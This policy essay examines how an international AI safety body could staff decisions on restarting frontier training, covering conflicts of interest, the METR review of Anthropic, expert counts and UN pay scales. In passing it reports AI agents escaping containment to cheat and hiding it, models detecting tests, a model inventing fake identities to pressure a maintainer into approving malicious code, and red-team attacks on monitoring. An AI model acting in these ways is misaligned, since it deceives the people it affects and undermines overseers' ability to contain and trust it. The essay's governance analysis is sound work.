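# Staffing an international AI safety body when most frontier experts work for AI developers

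## What would the body decide, and why is it hard to staff?

Frontier training is the training of AI models that match or exceed the capability of the best existing ones. The few companies that do it, known as developers, work mostly in the United States and China. During 2026, scientists, heads of government and some of the developers' own chiefs called for slower development or outside control of it, after models under test broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The most drastic proposal is a halt, an agreed international stop to frontier training. Proposals for a halt generally expect it to end, so somebody would one day have to make the restart decision, the judgement that a given kind of frontier training may resume. No existing body has the power to make that decision.

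Creating an international AI safety body would require finding people who can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Most people with that skill work for the companies that would be asking the body for permission to restart training.

### One restart decision

Suppose a halt has lasted eighteen months. When it began, one developer was two months into a training run. The developer saved the half-trained model and stopped the run, and now asks to finish training it.

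The request includes a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a planned system is acceptably safe. This one relies mainly on a forecast, in which the company extrapolates the finished model's abilities from smaller models it trained earlier and argues that none will be dangerous. The company also describes two fallbacks in case the forecast is wrong. It will test the model at intervals during the run to catch a dangerous ability early, and use monitoring and security to contain the model if the tests miss something. The file also contains test results from the half-trained model and records of the company's attempts to defeat its own monitoring.

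An experienced reader of the developer's file knows which claims to question. The forecast extrapolates from existing data, and governments agreed to the halt because they feared what lay beyond that data. Good test results may mean little if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, the computer scientist described AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it. The developer also chose what to put in the file, but someone who has run such training knows which results should exist by the second month and will notice when one is missing.

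The panel (the appointed experts who make or recommend the restart decision) then answers yes, no or not yet. A yes would probably carry conditions, such as a pause for retesting at fixed points. If the answer is "not yet", the panel returns the file with a list of missing evidence. This is the easiest answer to give because hardly anyone can show that it was wrong, but giving it five times in a row amounts to saying no without explaining why.

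Wrongly approving a model might do irreparable harm, while wrongly refusing one delays whatever good it would have done and strains the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants such a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of somebody's secret project against the risk of breaking the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Every refusal that looks unreasonable makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

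The one-word answer also combines two judgements, one about how likely the run is to produce a system that nobody can control and the other about how much of that likelihood is acceptable. Experience of frontier training helps people estimate the likelihood but gives them no special standing to decide what is acceptable. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want unemployment and concentration of power dealt with before a halt ends, and training models doesn't make an engineer an authority on either.

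### The panel and the technical staff

The panel would be small, perhaps one or two dozen people who read, argue and vote. The body's salaried technical staff would gather and test evidence for the panel. In the example, they would load the half-trained model, rerun the developer's tests, try tests of their own, read the logs and question the engineers. The panel would then decide whether their findings are enough.

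Rules that work for staff work badly for panel members. A colleague can repeat a staff member's test, so someone with a tie to the developer can still do useful work under supervision. Secondment is therefore an option for staff. This is a temporary posting to the body during which the home employer keeps the person's job open and often pays their salary. Nobody can check a panel member's vote by repeating it. The usual remedy for a panel member's conflict of interest is recusal, which means standing aside from that decision, but this removes the member's knowledge when the file comes from the developer they know best.

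The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a US framework under which a government office, CAISI, must evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a deadline would let the developer ship if the evaluation ran late, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. Under a halt, by contrast, a training run would stay off until the body approved it. A staff shortage would therefore hurt developers, giving them a strong reason to offer the body some of their own engineers.

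Today's international panels have an easier task because they don't decide whether training runs start or stop. The Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy (Bengio, 2026). The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, also assesses evidence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

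### Competence and trust

A panel is competent if its answers are usually right, and trusted if the parties bound by those answers accept them even when they dislike them.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the panel is competent. If it approves a run and no disaster follows, it may have been right or lucky. If it refuses, the run never happens and nobody learns what it would have produced. A panel that makes a handful of decisions in ten years won't build a long enough track record to settle the question, so people will judge it by what its members have done, where they come from and who pays them.

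Either quality can exist without the other. A panel of former training leads from American developers might correctly conclude that the run in the example is safe, but Beijing could see an American company getting permission from its old colleagues and let Chinese developers start up again. A panel of jurists and diplomats from every region might wrongly approve a run and have all governments honour the decision.

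Expertise and independence are hard to find in the same person because the surest way to learn how frontier training runs go wrong is to work at the companies that do them. The job brings a salary, friends, often shares and perhaps a next job. A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that a reasonable observer would expect to affect an expert's judgement, whether or not it does. An insider is an expert with a current job, contract or shareholding at a developer, and an outsider is an expert with none of these.

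An expert can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. When Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf raised this objection even while assuming that Amodei's concern was genuine. Amodei would accept part of it, since he has warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

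Some experts' ties could also bias them against approval. An engineer at a rival developer gains if the applicant has to wait, and would read a competitor's training methods during the review. If a panel of campaigners who had signed calls to ban the technology ruled against a developer, the developer would complain that they had made up their minds beforehand, and many neutral observers would find the complaint reasonable.

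The difficulty of staffing the body depends on whether outsiders can assess a safety case as well as insiders can. If enough of them can, the body only has to recruit them, but if not, every rule that excludes insiders also makes mistakes more likely. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Judging a training run may take less skill than carrying one out, which would widen the pool, or it may take rarer skills.

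### Who would sit on it, according to the proposals

Most proposals describe what a body should do and stop before the question of who would do it.

The shortest is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online explainer, the signatories as of October 2025 included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton but no leader of an AI company. The statement doesn't specify who would determine whether a consensus exists or which scientists would count towards it, and the choice of scientists could settle the result. Those who work for developers could withhold a consensus or help to manufacture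 one, but excluding them would leave out most people who have trained a frontier model. A scientific community can also form a view on whether superintelligence is controllable in general, but it cannot review a company's confidential files. Similar wording appears in an earlier proposal, cited in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to restrict development until "experts and policymakers are confident" of safety.

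MIRI's draft treaty is far more elaborate. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A restart could therefore mean raising the upper limit. A Coalition Technical Body would propose the change through its Director-General. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could refuse it, and either country would have a veto. The Council would also appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person at any time.

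Scher and colleagues would thus have experts make recommendations and two governments decide. This does a lot to secure the trust of Washington and Beijing, since neither can be outvoted, but much less to secure anyone else's. The article that creates these bodies lists seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal compliance, but sets no qualifications for their staff and no conflict-of-interest rules. The conditions for ending the halt are tentative too. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other things, a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. This test also depends on consensus, and it would be harder to apply after a long halt. They think the halt might last decades, and after ten years nobody would have recent experience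 of frontier training. Inspectors would also be interviewing the remaining experts to check that forbidden research has stopped.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes barring superintelligence for twenty years while governments build international institutions around AI. A fixed term postpones the staffing problem because no expert has to judge when the ban ends, but someone must still decide what happens after it expires.

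The letter that more than 400 scientists signed in October 2026 asks for something narrower. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), the body would standardise how developers contain their models, and would record the failures. Both tasks need technical staff. BetaKit doesn't mention restarts or membership. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) suggests a regulator with enforcement powers.

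Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has likened the idea to the Financial Stability Board, whose members come from finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and whose recommendations aren't binding. The Canadian Press doesn't report who would sit on the new board or how they would be chosen. If the comparison is a guide to its membership, the board would seat officials, who would need to get technical judgement from elsewhere. It would also evaluate models only after their training was over.

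In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes national legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The embedded evaluators matter most for staffing. They are outside examiners who work inside a developer with employee-like access, which is close to what an international body's technical staff would need.

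Anthropic, itself a developer, has also proposed one of the few explicit rules about independence. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator must have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. The fee a developer pays an evaluator is itself a financial tie, so the evaluator's independence would depend heavily on who assigns it. The rule covers evaluators, and a panel that votes on restarts would need a separate one.

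Bengio told the Security Council that developers must show "independent experts" that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy, which is the closest match to the example of the half-trained model. He asked for true scientific independence from the companies but did not say who should pick the experts.

Governments have used similar words. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for assessment by qualified external experts with sufficient access. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories seem to assume that the same people could easily be both qualified and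 external.

In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's presidency of the G20 as an opportunity, provided that Washington and Beijing join in. On 3 December Solomon was still telling reporters that a board was needed very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

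## Who is able to judge a restart, and where do they work?

Judging a file like the one for the half-trained model involves at least five kinds of work: forecasting what the finished run will produce, checking the capability tests, probing the safety case, assessing the security, and reading any evidence about the model's inner workings. Only forecasting clearly requires someone who has recently trained a frontier model. Outsiders already do much of the rest when a developer lets them see its data.

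### Which tasks need a frontier engineer?

To make its forecast, the developer records each smaller model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen before. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as the training computation C grows, roughly L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>, where E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants estimated from the small models. Extending the curve gives the large model's expected loss.

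Any good statistician could refit that curve. But nobody can tell from a loss figure whether the finished model will be able to design a pathogen or deceive its testers, and the curve holds only while the data, architecture and training method stay much the same. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Someone who has run large training jobs knows which changes have bent the curve before. A halt helps the body, at least at first, because while nobody trains frontier models, an engineer who left a developer on the day the halt began stays almost as up to date as the colleagues who remained.

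Testing a model's capabilities is a different skill from training one, and people outside the developers already do it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to METR's *Updates*. Testers have to get a model to perform at its best, detect cheating and work out whether the model can tell it is being tested. They can do this without having trained a model of the same size. A half-trained model is harder to test, because a system that has only learnt to predict text does badly on most tasks until further training teaches it to follow instructions. The technical staff would have to do some of that further training themselves or rely on the developer. Many people outside the developers have done it on smaller models.

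The tests may be a bigger problem than the testers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Experts working for AI developers have the same difficulty measuring them.

Probing a safety case mostly means finding the weak steps in an argument. In Anthropic's August report, for example, the case on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of the threats that matter. A careful outsider can test how well these claims fit together. Two of the supporting arguments are harder to check from outside, because one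 relies on the particular processes Anthropic used to train the models and the other on its experience of deliberately training models badly. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. That could save human reviewers time, but a model from the family under review is a questionable choice of reviewer.

Outsiders can find flaws in such a document, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's previous report, from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The reviewers objected that a staff survey central to the argument was too small and too coarse to support it, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate it fully. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They accepted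 the report's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A survey methodologist who had never trained a model could have raised several of these objections, but would have needed access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was private, including Anthropic's internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

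Security covers keeping thieves from copying the model and keeping the model from escaping. Preventing theft is demanding but familiar work, and people learn it in banks, cloud companies and intelligence services. Containing AI agents is newer. Even so, METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and had found several vulnerabilities new to the company's defenders. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The body would also need security specialists to protect itself. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that held a half-trained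 frontier model would attract much more capable attackers.

The last task is to look inside the model. A researcher might, for example, train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to detect when it is treating a situation as a test. This requires access to the complete model and a specialist, but the specialist need not have trained a frontier model. Many specialists learn these methods at universities and nonprofits, using models that anyone can download. But a method that works on those models may fail on a larger, secret one, and few outsiders have been able to check. Giving specialists access to the larger models would partly address this, as would hiring a few people who have done this work at a developer.

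### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available test of the view that only insiders can judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

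METR's main project was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. That is close to the evidence in a restart file. However, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators worked from records and conversations, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

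Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up.

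Access to data seems to have mattered more than experience. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Scores from public models alone were compatible with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that reading became hard to defend once the evaluators could add Anthropic's unreleased models. These capable people had been wrong because they lacked data, and they changed their minds within weeks of getting it.

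The evaluators also found places where Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. In its August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, but it affects whether the public believes Anthropic has reached a threshold in its safety policy, which is set at a doubling of the pace of progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models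 Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Even Anthropic's own researchers had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they estimated the boost to their own work at about twelve times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to combine the private data, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, later wrote that the company broadly agreed with the outside assessment's findings.

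The result applies only partly to a restart. Anthropic had chosen to invite the evaluators, its staff explained the numbers to them, and it could decline their requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. After an earlier review, in 2025, METR had warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game them. A company whose unfinished model depends on the verdict has a strong motive to game them. In that situation, a former insider would be useful on the technical staff because they could tell when an explanation was false.

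The outsiders were also not entirely separate from the company. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The offer suggests that METR's staff are good enough for a developer to want to hire them. It also shows how easily a reviewer could join the developer partway through a review.

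Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how the redactions limit outside review. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and saw only the public version. She could work out from it that a doubling of overall progress implied a much larger boost to each researcher's work, perhaps tenfold, but she could not examine METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic had redacted them.

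A committee of the British parliament has also tried to see the full text. In correspondence titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on 4 December but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Redaction on this scale was unusual. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in the year, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did not. That review was a lighter exercise, based only on the internal version of the August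 report. The heavy redactions came when evaluators wrote about how quickly a developer was learning to build better models, and a restart file would be full of such material. Unless the body can compel access and keep secrets, in practice only the people the developer lets in will be able to judge a restart.

### Where the experts work

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their publications to census records of their employers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average, while their patents multiplied. A committee that chose panel members by their publication lists would therefore see less output from many researchers just as they were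 learning how companies build AI.

These figures don't separate insiders from outsiders. Akcigit and colleagues count every employer that is not a university or similar school as industry, including banks, hospitals and nonprofits like METR, so most of the 68% have presumably never worked for a developer. Academics also earn a growing share of their income from second jobs, and the census records miss most consulting contracts. A professor who advises a developer two days a month appears in the data as an academic but would be an insider on the panel. The employment shares also stop in 2019, before the boom in large language models.

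Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. American organisations made 59 of the notable models and Chinese organisations made 35. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so industry's share of frontier training is probably higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as the size of their training data or how long training took, so outsiders can't keep up by reading. They can still learn by training smaller models. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The people who built it know modern training first-hand without having worked on the largest runs.

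Technical AI safety researchers are the group closest to the body's needs. According to a count posted online in 2025, about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety at some 70 organisations, including the developers' own safety teams. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was among the three largest specialities. The total is rough because the compiler made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He acknowledged that he might have undercounted Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that he had left out people who work on safety only some of the time. He also listed one organisation twice by mistake. His estimates for past years have tended to rise with each revision, so a reader suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

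Governments employ some of the remaining outsiders. Chris Elmore of the Foreign Office told MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). In one AISI test, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers of access among the gaps in British law. The estimate below assumes that AISI, CAISI in the United States and their counterparts elsewhere have 100 to 400 technical staff in total, which seems reasonable but is not based on an official head count.

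### How many people could judge a restart?

A rough estimate can start from all AI researchers and narrow that group step by step. Every percentage below the table's first row is a guess. The low column comes from multiplying the pessimistic guesses together, and the high column from multiplying the optimistic ones.

| Group | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers worldwide | 100,000 | 200,000 | The 42,000 whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked make up between about a fifth and two-fifths of the total |
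| Able to contribute to frontier research | 5,000 | 30,000 | 5% to 15%, which fits the guess by Scher and colleagues of thousands or tens of thousands |
| Also able to judge a safety case | 500 | 6,000 | 10% to 20% know enough about testing, security or models' inner workings to find the faults |
| No job, contract or shares at a developer | 50 | 900 | 10% to 15%, well below the 32% of US researchers who worked at universities in 2019 |

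The 42,000 in the first row could be too high, because it includes people who have since retired, or too low, because Akcigit and colleagues could match only 63% of authorships to a person and researchers who entered the field recently are missing. The last row matters most. If frontier skill were spread like AI research in general, nearly a third of those able to judge would be at universities. But it is surely more concentrated at developers, since hardly anyone else can afford to train frontier models. Some of the academics also consult for developers, and people who leave a developer often keep their shares, which makes them insiders too.

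The table also assumes that a judge must be able to do frontier research, but METR's reviews suggest otherwise. A second estimate can start with the number of safety researchers. The 2025 count was 600, growing at about 21% a year, which gives roughly 730 for 2026, or 1,450 if the count missed as many people as it found. If 40% to 60% of them have no tie to a developer, and 20% to 40% of those could judge a whole safety case rather than one speciality within it, about 60 to 350 remain. Government testers, security specialists and former developer staff who have sold their shares might add 40 to 250 people not already counted, for a total of between 100 and 600.

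The two estimates overlap, and a few hundred people worldwide is a fair summary of both, though it could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The number could rise quickly, because a good engineer can learn to evaluate models much faster than a new scientist can be trained, and money is available. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Far fewer people could assess a developer's forecast. If between 1,000 and 5,000 people have worked directly on frontier runs, and 2% to 4% of them have since left and kept no shares or contracts, there are between 20 and 200 outsiders with that experience. A strict rule against ties would barely affect the body's ability to review arguments or security, but would make forecasts much harder to judge.

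The severity of the shortage depends on how many people the body needs. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or about 27 person-weeks, on one hard question. Five tasks of that size would take one person roughly three years. A restart review would take much more work, since the staff would have to test the model and check the records themselves. At ten times the effort, one file would occupy about thirty people for a year. Two files a year and a panel of two dozen would then require some 84 qualified people. On the second estimate, that is one in seven of the eligible outsiders if the pool is large and nearly all of them if it is small. Most already work at places like METR and AISI, so each one who joined the body would reduce the outside scrutiny that exists today.

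## Could an international body hire them away from the developers?

There may be as few as 20 people outside the developers who can assess a developer's forecast, so the body would probably have to recruit some engineers from the developers. If forecasting takes up a fifth of a thirty-person review, the body would need only about twelve such engineers to review two files a year. It might persuade that many to take a large pay cut, though no public body could outbid the developers for their whole workforce.

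### How large is the pay gap?

The pay gap between industry and universities has widened over two decades for the top AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in American industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. The true gap is probably larger, because the industry figure excludes unexercised stock options and any rise in the value of shares employees already own.

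Most researchers in industry earned far less than this. Between 2011 and 2021 the men averaged $158,000 and the women $113,000, which many public employers could match. But AI developers pay even their average employee about as much as other companies pay their stars. Anthropic's staff bill reached $1.7 billion in a single quarter, or about $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026). That is an average of nearly $1.3 million a year across all staff, from researchers to recruiters. At OpenAI, share awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Wall Street Journal, cited in Fortune, 2026). A few very large awards may pull both averages up, so the typical employee probably gets less.

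### Why the UN pays what it does

If the body belonged to the UN, an experienced engineer would probably join at grade P-5, the level of a senior specialist. The International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* lists a net base salary of $103,165 to $126,441 for that grade in 2026. The UN adds a percentage for the local cost of living, which in January was 72.7% in New York and 86.8% in Switzerland (Pagan, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026*). The engineer would take home $178,000 to $218,000 in New York, or $193,000 to $236,000 in Geneva. Even an under-secretary-general, one of the UN's highest ranks, takes home only about $299,000 in New York.

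These salaries follow from the Noblemaire principle, which ties UN professional pay to the best-paid national civil service so that the UN can recruit from every country. Casquebleu's blog post *Are UN staff actually overpaid?* quotes the original reasoning of the League of Nations, which based its pay on British salaries because lower pay would not have attracted British staff of the required standing. The UN has used the US federal civil service as its benchmark since 1945.

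The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) aims to keep UN net pay in New York at 110% to 120% of US federal pay in Washington, and acts when the ratio reaches 113% or 117%, according to *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. The ICSC's *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025) estimates that year's ratio at 117.0%, which leaves little room for a rise. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* reports that the Commission reviewed the limits in July 2026 and left them unchanged.

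The same 2025 report checked whether any other country had overtaken the United States. Austria came closest, with cash pay 25.6% lower after adjusting for living costs. Staff representatives wanted the Commission to consider Switzerland and Singapore too, but it said its current method didn't allow this. Adding them would not have changed much for AI engineers, since the principle uses only government pay for comparison. That worked well when a country's best administrators were civil servants, but the people who know how to train frontier models never worked for a civil service, so matching civil service pay doesn't attract them.

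The rule applies only to the UN's "common system", which includes the International Atomic Energy Agency and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The OECD and the World Bank are outside it and set their own pay, and ICSC found that they paid 26.0% and 30.2% more than the UN, respectively. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is also outside the system but has chosen to follow the UN scale. A treaty could leave the AI body outside too. At the World Bank's premium, the engineer in New York would take home between $232,000 and $284,000, which is a useful rise but still a small fraction of what developers pay.

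### What London and Brussels pay

Britain's AISI gets around its civil service pay scale by adding a "technical talent allowance" to technical staff's base salary. AISI's *Careers* page describes the allowance as part of their total salary. In one advert, AISI offered a base of £42,495 at one level plus an allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, which at least doubled the salary. In another, it said most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary. An international body could do the same by keeping the UN grades and adding an allowance for scarce skills.

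The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI law, offered very lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| Employer | Pay per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average for 2025 | $1.5 million | Share awards alone |
| Anthropic, average for 2026 | $1.3 million | Staff bill for one quarter, multiplied by four |
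| UN senior specialist, New York | $178,000 to $218,000 | Take-home pay |
| AISI, most offers | $88,000 to $196,000 | Before tax, without pension |
| EU AI Office, 2025 adverts | $55,000 to $120,000 | Lightly taxed salary |

AISI has hired faster than the EU office, and pay explains only part of the difference. By August 2025, AISI had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical, and had recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Its chair told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Hiring at the EU office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. At least two of the EU office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

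The EU has kept most of these conditions. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 posts during 2027, including lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists. Recruits must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test. They get a one-year contract, which the Commission may extend to six years in total. An engineer at a developer would therefore give up a secure and very well-paid job for one that is guaranteed for only a year.

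A senior UN specialist in New York takes home roughly what AISI's better-paid recruits earn before tax, so a UN body that could hire as freely as AISI might attract similar people. It is less clear that it could keep them, since AISI now lists Irving and its former research director, Yarin Gal, as past staff.

### Shares, contracts and passports

For many engineers, salary matters less than the shares they have not yet received. Developers usually award shares that "vest", meaning that employees earn them in instalments over several years and lose the rest if they leave. Companies traditionally made new recruits wait twelve months for the first instalment. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and later abolished it for new recruits. The change lets recent recruits leave with some shares, but anyone who leaves still gives up the later instalments.

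EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the shares behind Anthropic employees' options and stock units by the $83 price at which the company sold shares to the public, which gives about $43.9 million per worker. This overstates what an employee would lose by leaving, because employees must pay to exercise options and would keep whatever has already vested. Stock units, which employees receive without paying for them, come to about $16 million per worker on the same figures. No salary on the UN scale would make up for losing even a quarter of that.

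The shares an engineer keeps cause the opposite problem, because they leave the new recruit with a financial stake in the developer. The body would have to require recruits to sell them. This is easier once the developer is listed on a stock market, although recruits usually have to wait some months after the listing. Selling can also bring a large tax bill. US federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax by reinvesting in diversified funds. Governments could offer the body's staff a similar concession, which would cost far less than matching developers' salaries.

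Non-compete clauses, which forbid departing employees to work for a rival, are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce them. British and Chinese law allow them within limits. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to clauses lasting up to a year, while continuing to pay those employees. The body would not be a competitor, so many clauses would not apply to it. A developer might still argue that a former engineer could pass secrets to rivals through the body, and even a weak claim could delay a recruit for months.

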